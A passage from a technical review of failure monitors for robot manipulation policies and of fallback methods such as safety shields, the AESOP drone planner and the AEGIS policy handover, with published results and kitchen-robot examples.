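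The failures also differ. In 37% of the failed runs on LIBERO-X, the robot handled the wrong object. An arm can move as smoothly towards the wrong cup as towards the right one, so neither the disagreement between chunks nor their size necessarily changes. SAFE and VLA-TuG use signals that contain the image and the instruction, which could reveal the mismatch. Wrong-object failures cannot fully explain why ActProbe trails, because it also trails on LIBERO-10, where they account for at most 2% of failures.

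No combination of policy and tasks appears in both halves of the table. Even the two LIBERO tests differ, because Podolinsky and colleagues partly blocked the camera's view in half of their LIBERO-10 runs to provoke failures. That team had only about ten runs per task on LIBERO-X, while Huang and colleagues had up to 50 and found that ActProbe improves with more data. Each team had to run the other methods itself, and a team usually knows its own method best.

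SAFE's detection time and accuracy also depend on which labels a paper uses. Podolinsky and colleagues kept the original labels, while *ReAP* replaced them with rising ones. For one version of SAFE with OpenVLA, this replacement moved the average detection time from 0.93 of the run to 0.64, counting missed failures as 1, but lowered balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69.

The last row of the table matters most for a designer. VLA-TuG scored 25.8% on unseen real-robot tasks, only about 6 points above random alarms, and its results varied by almost 12 points between splits. On familiar real tasks it scored 47.6%. Part of the gap between simulation and the real robot may come from the training data, which covered only seven tasks per split. The type of failure may also contribute, since failed grasps made up 57% of the failures on the real robot and 9% on LIBERO-X. Whether a grasp holds can depend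 on friction or a difference of a few millimetres, which the policy's signals may not reflect beforehand.

### A hard task, a long run or a real warning sign

A monitor can predict failures well without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. It may base its predictions on how hard the task is, or on whether the run has already lasted unusually long.

In one of *ReAP*'s tests, many of the failures can be predicted from the task alone. The policy π0.5 attempted eight simulated tasks and succeeded in 20% to 72.5% of runs, depending on the task. A monitor could recognise only the task and raise an alarm at the start of every run of the four tasks that π0.5 usually fails. If the test runs match the published success rates, this monitor would catch 70% of the failures and raise false alarms in 28% of the successful runs. Its time-weighted accuracy would be 0.71, compared with 0.70 for ReAP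 and less for every other monitor tested. ReAP caught more failures, about 86%, with almost the same rate of false alarms, but it caught them later.

There is evidence that ReAP does more than recognise tasks. With another policy, which succeeded in more than half of its runs on every task, the best rule based only on the task reaches 0.59, while ReAP reached 0.65. Swapping the commands also reduced accuracy, even though the task stayed the same. But high time-weighted accuracy on tasks of unequal difficulty is weak evidence of foresight.

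ActProbe's inputs include the task instruction, which stays the same throughout a run. In tests on five categories of kitchen task, removing the instruction lowered the AUROC by less than 1 point for closing things and by almost 20 points for making coffee. The instruction may help the probe identify which motions are normal for a task, as Huang and colleagues intend, but it may also indicate how often that task fails.

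Difficulty can depend on the place as well as the task. *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle et al., 2026) divided the space around a simulated robot into small cubes and recorded which ones the gripper passed through in 96,000 attempts to pick up an object. It then rated each cube by how much more often it appeared in failed runs than in successful ones. These ratings alone separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.70, slightly better than measures of unstable motion, which reached at most 0.66. The test used complete runs, so some cubes may have high ratings only because the gripper goes there after missing the object. Others may mark positions where the policy is weak, and a robot could use their ratings before it starts to move.

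A forecast based on task difficulty can be useful because the robot can decline a task it usually fails. But the robot would also decline runs that would have succeeded, and the forecast doesn't show when a failure, such as a glass slipping, is about to happen.

Long runs cause a similar problem, because in LIBERO elapsed time alone can distinguish complete failed runs from successful ones. ActProbe receives elapsed time as an input. With OpenVLA on unseen tasks, its AUROC was 73% in the first quarter of the run and 99% over the whole run. The 99% could come almost entirely from elapsed time, which may also have raised the 73%.

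The memory in SAFE, VLA-TuG and Foresight can also track elapsed time. In *ReAP*, the threshold depends on time, and the best-performing version uses the fraction of the run that has passed. A robot in the middle of a task would have to estimate the run's total length to calculate this. When the threshold depended on elapsed time instead, the detector's time-weighted accuracy with OpenVLA fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

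Predicting failure from elapsed time is good enough for some purposes. Huang and colleagues used ActProbe to stop runs that seemed likely to fail while a policy practised a task in simulation, and the policy reached its usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer steps. Some of that saving came from restarting successful runs immediately, which needs no monitor. In simulation, a false alarm wastes only one practice run, and a late alarm causes no physical damage.

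The best evidence for real warning signs comes from VLA-TuG's test on new skills. The probe was trained only on the steps before each mistake and tested on a skill absent from its training data, and late alarms did not count. It scored 39.0%, well above the 20% for random alarms, although it may still have been picking up on some new tasks' resemblance to hard ones from training. ReAP's result on three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks is less encouraging. Its time-weighted accuracy was 0.57, compared with 0.50 for a useless monitor, even though the researchers had calibrated the threshold on those tasks.

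A stricter test would compare failed and successful runs of the same task at the same elapsed time. If the score rises in the failed runs a second or two before the mistake and stays low in the successful ones, neither the difficulty of the task nor the length of the run can explain the difference. The dataset that Podolinsky and colleagues released contains the outcomes and failure times needed for this test, but it has about ten runs per task, so the test would have to combine many tasks.

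### What a forecast can know about hidden conditions

Suppose a robot lifts 100 glasses that look identical to its cameras, but five are wet. The images, the instruction and the robot's position are the same each time until the fingers touch the glass. Before then, any monitor that uses only these inputs must give all 100 lifts the same score, apart from random noise, so it cannot identify the five wet glasses.

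More training data does not remove this limit. If the data include wet glasses, a well-trained model will put the risk at 5% for each lift. That figure is correct and can justify a precaution, such as a firmer grip on every lift, but it is useless as an alarm because acting on it would stop 95 good lifts for every 5 bad ones.

A world model has the same limitation. Given an image of a glass that looks dry, it predicts what usually happens to dry glasses, so the state it predicts after contact looks safe. ContactGuard could warn that the fingers are about to close beside the handle if the misalignment is visible beforehand, but a film of water the camera cannot see would not change its prediction.

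When an object looks unfamiliar, such as a stemmed glass, the forecast depends on what the monitor has learned. A probe trained on failures with tumblers may give the stemmed glass an ordinary score. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images would raise an alarm, but the alarm wouldn't show whether the grasp will fail. *ReAP* suggests that Foresight's video training may help it in new settings, and recommends testing both methods on the same unfamiliar tasks to find out.

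Events that start outside the robot's view also limit forecasting. No signal from the policy can show that someone in the next room is about to walk in and put a pan on the counter. Once the pan is visible, a predictor can check the next action chunk against it before the arm moves. But if someone puts the pan down during a chunk, the prediction for that chunk is out of date.

A monitor can detect a hidden condition when the condition changes something the monitor measures. SAFE, ActProbe, VLA-TuG, ReAP and Foresight do not read touch or force sensors directly, so they can detect a slipping glass only through the images or the policy's reaction to them. Comparing a world model's prediction with what the camera then records could also help. If the model predicts that the glass will rise by 2 cm and it rises by only 1 cm, the difference is strong evidence of a slip, but by then the glass has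 already slid 1 cm through the fingers.

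## Fallbacks when an alarm may come too late

If neither the cameras nor the policy's signals show that a glass is wet, even a perfect forecast comes too late. A designer can then improve what the robot does after the alarm, or restrict its motion so that safety depends less on an alarm. Either way, the robot needs a safe state it can reach in time, and in some tasks standing still is not safe.

### When standing still is not safe

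An arm that stops on top of someone's hand keeps it trapped, and after a category 0 stop the arm has no power to back away. At the hand stiffness used earlier, a force of 140 newtons compresses the hand by about 2 mm, so the arm would only have to back off slightly farther than that to release it. A fallback for clamping should therefore keep the motors powered and reverse the last part of the motion.

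If an arm stops while carrying a pan of hot oil over a seated person, the oil stays above the person and will fall if the grip fails. Braking can also spill it. If the pan has a radius of 12 cm and is filled to 1 cm below the rim, sudden braking at more than about 0.4 m/s² spills oil. Stopping at that rate from 0.5 m/s takes about 1.2 seconds and 30 cm. The arm is in a safe state only once the pan is on the hob, and getting it there may take even longer.

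A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts the power, a robot that leans slightly falls over in about a second, as calculated earlier for a rigid leg. If its knees also give way, its trunk can drop 60 cm in as little as 0.35 seconds. The robot therefore needs enough warning to crouch, sit down or take a step before the power is cut.

Falls by bipedal robots can be predicted further ahead than most of the failures discussed so far. *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023) estimates how soon a standing robot will fall after a fault, such as a sudden or slowly growing push.

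| Simulated fault | Actual lead time | Predicted lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 2.95 s | 2 s |
| Slowly growing | 2.25 s | 2 s |
| Intermittent | 1.50 s | 1 s |

All three predictions were too short, which is the safer kind of error. In two runs on a real robot, the method predicted 1 second, but the researchers had no true lead time to compare it with. These lead times also apply only if the robot's controller keeps working. Cutting the power in response to the alarm may make the robot fall sooner than it would have without the alarm.

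Some falls are unavoidable by the time a monitor can recognise them. *SafeFall* (2025) trains a predictor for those falls together with a controller that reduces the damage to the robot. Such a controller can't replace keeping people clear of the robot, because a humanoid that protects its own joints may still land on a child.

Safety standards do not yet settle what such a robot should do. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes actively balanced machines, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's 2025 project entry. By June 2026, the standard had become a committee draft, still an early stage. It covers only industrial environments,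 so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. Its scope also excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, so it might not cover a legged robot that carries hot oil.

### A stop that is ready before the robot moves

For an arm that can safely stand still, Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe a method that needs no alarm from a learned monitor. The robot carries out the next piece of a motion only if a safe stop from the end of that piece is already available. In their simulation, a learned policy chose new target positions for the joints every 200 milliseconds, and a separate program, the safety shield, repeated these steps every 4 milliseconds:

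1. Plan the next 4 milliseconds of the motion towards the target, followed by a full stop along the same path.
2. Calculate every place that each part of the person's body could reach before the arm stands still, moving in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.
3. Calculate the space that the arm would sweep during the same time.
4. If the two spaces never overlap, store the new stop and carry out the next piece of the motion.
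5. If they overlap, discard the new motion and follow the stop stored in the previous cycle.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Every accepted piece of motion comes with a verified stop, so whenever a check fails, the arm can still follow the last verified stop. While it brakes, the shield keeps testing new motions, and the arm speeds up again as soon as one passes.

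This shortens the response, because the robot has nothing left to plan when a check fails. The robot also waits only a few milliseconds instead of waiting for the next policy call. Each check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop. With the limits in the simulation, a joint at its full speed of 2 radians per second still needs about 0.23 seconds to stop, and a person could move 45 cm in that time. The shield therefore starts to brake while the person is still at least 45 cm from the arm's path.

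### Why the shield need not recognise anything unusual

The shield only compares two regions of space, whereas a novelty monitor has to decide whether a scene differs from the training data. A cook's lunge for a falling spoon may be unlike anything in the training data, but step 2 already includes it as long as the cook's hand stays below 2 metres per second. The shield can also handle new kinds of policy error, because it checks the robot's motion and not the reason for it.

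Thumm and Althoff's training runs are a demanding test of this. For the first 5,000 steps, the policy chose its actions at random, and the shield still prevented every dangerous collision. Without the shield, the policy caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of the episodes in which it had to reach random positions.

The shield did not lower the policy's final success rate in that test. The policy reached its goal in about 65% of episodes by the end of training, with or without the shield. In another 10% of the shielded episodes, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers count as a safe collision. Most of the remaining shielded episodes ran out of time because the person was blocking the goal.

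In a second test, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded policy never learned to go around and still hit the person in about 25% of episodes late in training. The shielded policy did learn to go around, probably because collisions no longer ended its training episodes early.

The simulated person's movements came from a single recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench, shifted by up to 20 cm and one second, so the experiment covered little variety. The guarantee, however, depends on the assumptions behind the calculation rather than on the recording: a tracking system locates the person's joints within a known error, nobody moves faster than the speed limit, and the arm follows its planned path exactly.

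Adapting the method to policies that output action chunks takes an extra step. According to *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), earlier shields accept only a single target where the robot comes to rest, so a robot given a chunk of many small movements would have to stop at each one or skip some. The new method first fits a smooth path through the chunk, and the shield then slows or stops the robot along that path. The robot stays on the path because a shield that pushed the arm sideways could move it into positions the learned policy wasn't trained on.

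### Letting the robot touch people gently

A shield that forbids all contact often stops an arm that works next to someone. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) presents a version, SARA shield, that permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The permitted energy depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the arm could clamp the person.

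The shield rules out clamping against a surface if the person can't reach the surface in the time considered, the gap between the arm and the surface stays wider than the body part, or the arm is moving away from the surface. A similar check covers clamping between two parts of the arm.

The distinction matters most for sharp tools. For contact between a hand and a tool with an edge, the shield permits 0.375 joules if the hand can move away but only 0.02 joules if the arm could clamp it. With an effective mass of 4.3 kg, the value at the contact point in one of the tests, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second. If the shield treated clamping as possible everywhere, it would hold sharp tools to the lower limit even where the hand could move away.

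Thumm and colleagues tested the energy limits on a real robot arm, which pressed four tool shapes against a force gauge set up to imitate five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The researchers entered the position of the imitated body part by hand, so this did not test the tracking. In a further test, the arm hit a pendulum, and the height of the swing never indicated more energy than the shield allowed. This is weaker evidence because the swing does not reflect energy lost in the impact.

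The energy limits reduce only the first peak of force. The researchers therefore added a force sensor that triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds, to keep the arm from continuing to press on a clamped hand. Even this shield relies on an alarm after contact, but the arm is moving slowly enough for the alarm to be useful.

### What a stored stop misses

Neither version of the shield protects a glass that slips out of the gripper. The calculation covers the space the arm can occupy, but not where its load may fall or spill. An arm could pour boiling water onto someone's lap without coming within reach of the person.

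In the example with the cast-iron pan, the shield would slow or stop the arm only while the hand putting down the pan is nearby. Once the hand withdraws, a check that compares the arm only with the person would let the glass hit the pan. The designer could add obstacles to the model, but a camera would then have to detect the pan first, which again introduces detection latency.

A mistake in the model of the surroundings can also make the shield too permissive. SARA shield needs the shapes of all surfaces against which the arm could clamp someone. If a drawer is open but the model shows it as closed, the shield may treat a hand in front of the drawer as free to move. With an edged tool, it would then permit almost 19 times as much energy as it should.

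The model of the person can be wrong too. SARA shield assumes that people move at no more than 1.6 metres per second. During a stop of 0.23 seconds, a child running at 3 metres per second covers 69 cm instead of the assumed 37. The shield also assumes that people do not deliberately move into a harmful contact, and it cannot protect someone the tracking system does not detect. Better monitoring of the policy would not reveal these failures of measurement.

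### Keeping several fallbacks open

A robot can carry out a stored stop without judging what went wrong. With a load such as the hot pan, though, it may have to choose between several fallbacks, and large models that can assess an unfamiliar situation take seconds to respond. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system designed to allow for that delay and tested on a small drone.

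The designer first defines recovery regions where the drone can stay safely, such as a second landing site or a zone for hovering. At every time step, the planner computes a normal route and a route to each recovery region. All the recovery routes must share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the slow model may take.

A fast detector turns a short description of the visible objects into an embedding, looks up the most similar embeddings from stored normal scenes and raises an alarm if the match is poor. The alarm sends the scene to a large language model, the slow reasoner, and at the same time commits the planner to keeping the recovery routes open. In practice the drone usually slows down. When the slow reasoner responds, the drone either continues its task or takes the chosen recovery route, which is still available.

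Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone then reaches the chosen region within the planner's horizon plus one step. The proof requires an accurate model of the drone's motion, at least one recovery route that is open at the start, and a response within K.

In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the region that the language model chose. An earlier planner, which also keeps a fallback available but ignores the model's delay, did so in 23% of them. A planner that started looking for a route only after the alarm did so in 15%. All three planners had to carry out the same kind of decision, so the difference comes from how they planned for the delay.

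The simulation set K to 1.5 seconds, and the planner looked 4 seconds ahead. The delays that the researchers measured with real hardware were longer:

| Component | Mean time |
|---|---|
| Detecting objects and computing the embedding | 0.053 s |
| Planning all routes | 0.023 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with step-by-step reasoning | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 18.9 s |

The real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo. It landed normally among familiar clutter, diverted to a second box when another drone occupied the first, and went to a holding zone when both were occupied. The detector raised an alarm when the drone first saw a keyboard on the ground, and the language model correctly let the drone land. GPT-4 would have been too slow for a planning horizon of 4 seconds. Both models are now old, and a newer one that runs on the robot may be much faster, but K has to cover its slowest response,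 not the average.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the decision is correct. Given text descriptions of unusual situations for an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases, and the air taxi would have continued as normal in the other 11%. GPT-4 also chose a fallback in 10% of the harmless cases.

Unlike the shield, AESOP has to detect that something is unusual. In simulated driving scenes, the embedding model used on the drone detected 69% of the anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate. A larger model detected 95% with the same false-alarm rate. A version that worked directly from images raised false alarms in 57% of normal scenes when its stored scenes came from other routes, mostly because the streets looked slightly different.

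Sinha and colleagues tested the detector for a warehouse arm only on written descriptions, so nobody knows how well the planner would work with such an arm. In the kitchen, the recovery regions might be the hob and a heatproof mat by the sink. The planner would have to choose routes that still let the arm put the pan down on either, and avoid carrying it above anyone in the meantime. With a K of 1.5 seconds, a pan moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 75 cm before the routes split. That is more than many kitchen counters allow, so the arm would have to slow down.

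### Calling in a stronger policy

When the likely failure is an incomplete task, the robot may not need to stop. AEGIS, described earlier, responds to an early warning by handing control to a stronger policy, which continues the task. Chen's June 2026 preprint tested it only in simulation, where the weak policy failed in 646 of 700 runs. AEGIS rescued 10.1% of those failures, compared with 4.6% for untimed switching that gave the stronger policy the same number of steps.

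The warning therefore helped to choose the right moment, though how much it helped is less certain. Simulated runs came out differently on different computers, and 212 of the 700 runs had more than one version. When Chen chose randomly among these versions 2,000 times, the lead over untimed switching was always positive, but its median was 2.5 percentage points instead of 5.4.

Even with the warning, 581 of the 646 runs failed. The limits of the fallback policy explain many of these failures. When the stronger policy controlled the robot from the start, it succeeded in only 31.9% of the runs that the weak policy had failed, so a perfect warning at the first step would have left about 440 failures. Handing over later rescued 65 runs, about a third as many as starting with the stronger policy. This may be because the warning came too late or because the stronger policy could not continue from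 the arm's position at handover.

Something in the setup may also have held the stronger policy back. It succeeded in 36% of all 700 runs, compared with about 95% in a pilot on these tasks. The weak policy's success rate also dropped, from 33% in the pilot to 8%. With a better fallback, the same warnings might rescue many more runs.

Going back to an earlier point in the task and trying again rescued 15.5% of the failures, more than AEGIS did. Chen describes this alternative in one place as a second attempt by the weak policy and in another as a strong policy taking over, so it is unclear why it did better. A real robot could use it only for steps it can undo, such as misplacing a cup but not breaking one.

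The handover also spoiled 10 of the 54 runs in which the weak policy would have succeeded, but the number of successful runs still doubled, from 54 to 109. With a policy that usually succeeds, the handover could spoil more runs than it rescues. If the policy succeeded in 90% of runs and the same proportions applied, AEGIS would rescue 1% of all runs and spoil almost 17%.

### What each remedy costs

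These remedies act on different terms of the timing condition. Slower motion and more distance lengthen the time-to-harm. A stored stop shortens the response because the robot doesn't have to plan a fallback. Checking a motion before the robot carries it out avoids waiting for evidence of danger, as long as the model used for the check includes that danger.

Thumm and colleagues compared several of these remedies on the same recordings of six people doing manual tasks, such as stacking blocks, close to a stationary arm. They simulated how far the arm would have progressed along its path next to these people, as a share of the distance it would have covered without any protection. The figures are for a blunt tool.

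| Remedy | Main effect | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | More distance | 7% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | Slower motion | 39% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | Slower motion near people | 65% |
| Stored stop, no contact with a moving arm | Check before motion, faster response | 59% |
| Stored stop, gentle contact permitted | The same, with limited energy | 93% |

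A fixed distance reduces the arm's work so much here because the person was almost always within it. The stored stop also prevents contact with a moving arm, but it recalculates the necessary distance in every cycle, so the arm can keep working much of the time. Permitting gentle contact recovers most of the remaining lost work. In trials with a real arm and people who could see it move, the two shields reached 56% and 94%, close to the simulated values.

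In an empty kitchen, the order would change, because a distance rule doesn't slow the arm when nobody is near, while a constant limit of 0.25 metres per second slows it all day. That limit also isn't safe for every robot. Thumm and colleagues point out that at this speed a heavy arm can exceed the force limits, and even a light arm can cause injuries with a sharp tool.

A geometric check is fast, taking 0.41 milliseconds per cycle in SARA shield, but it covers only the bodies and surfaces in its model. A learned predictor such as the one in *Foresight* can also detect that a grasp is about to fail. But each task would take almost 50% longer if the robot waited for the predictor's score before every 400-millisecond policy step.

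The downside of AESOP's planning is harder to state, because Sinha and colleagues do not report how much longer the drone took when it slowed down to keep its fallback options available. For AEGIS, the downsides are the spoiled runs and the computing time of the stronger policy, which was in control for 38% of the steps.

If a load is still unsafe when the robot stops, a designer could in principle store a longer fallback. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the shield to other kinds of robots, provided that each can always reach a state in which it stays safe indefinitely. A robot carrying the hot pan would reach that state by putting the pan on the hob. If that takes 1.5 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second can cover 2.4 metres. To guarantee that nobody comes under the pan, the shield would have to block the move whenever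 someone is within 2.4 metres of the pan's route, which in most kitchens means whenever anyone is in the room.
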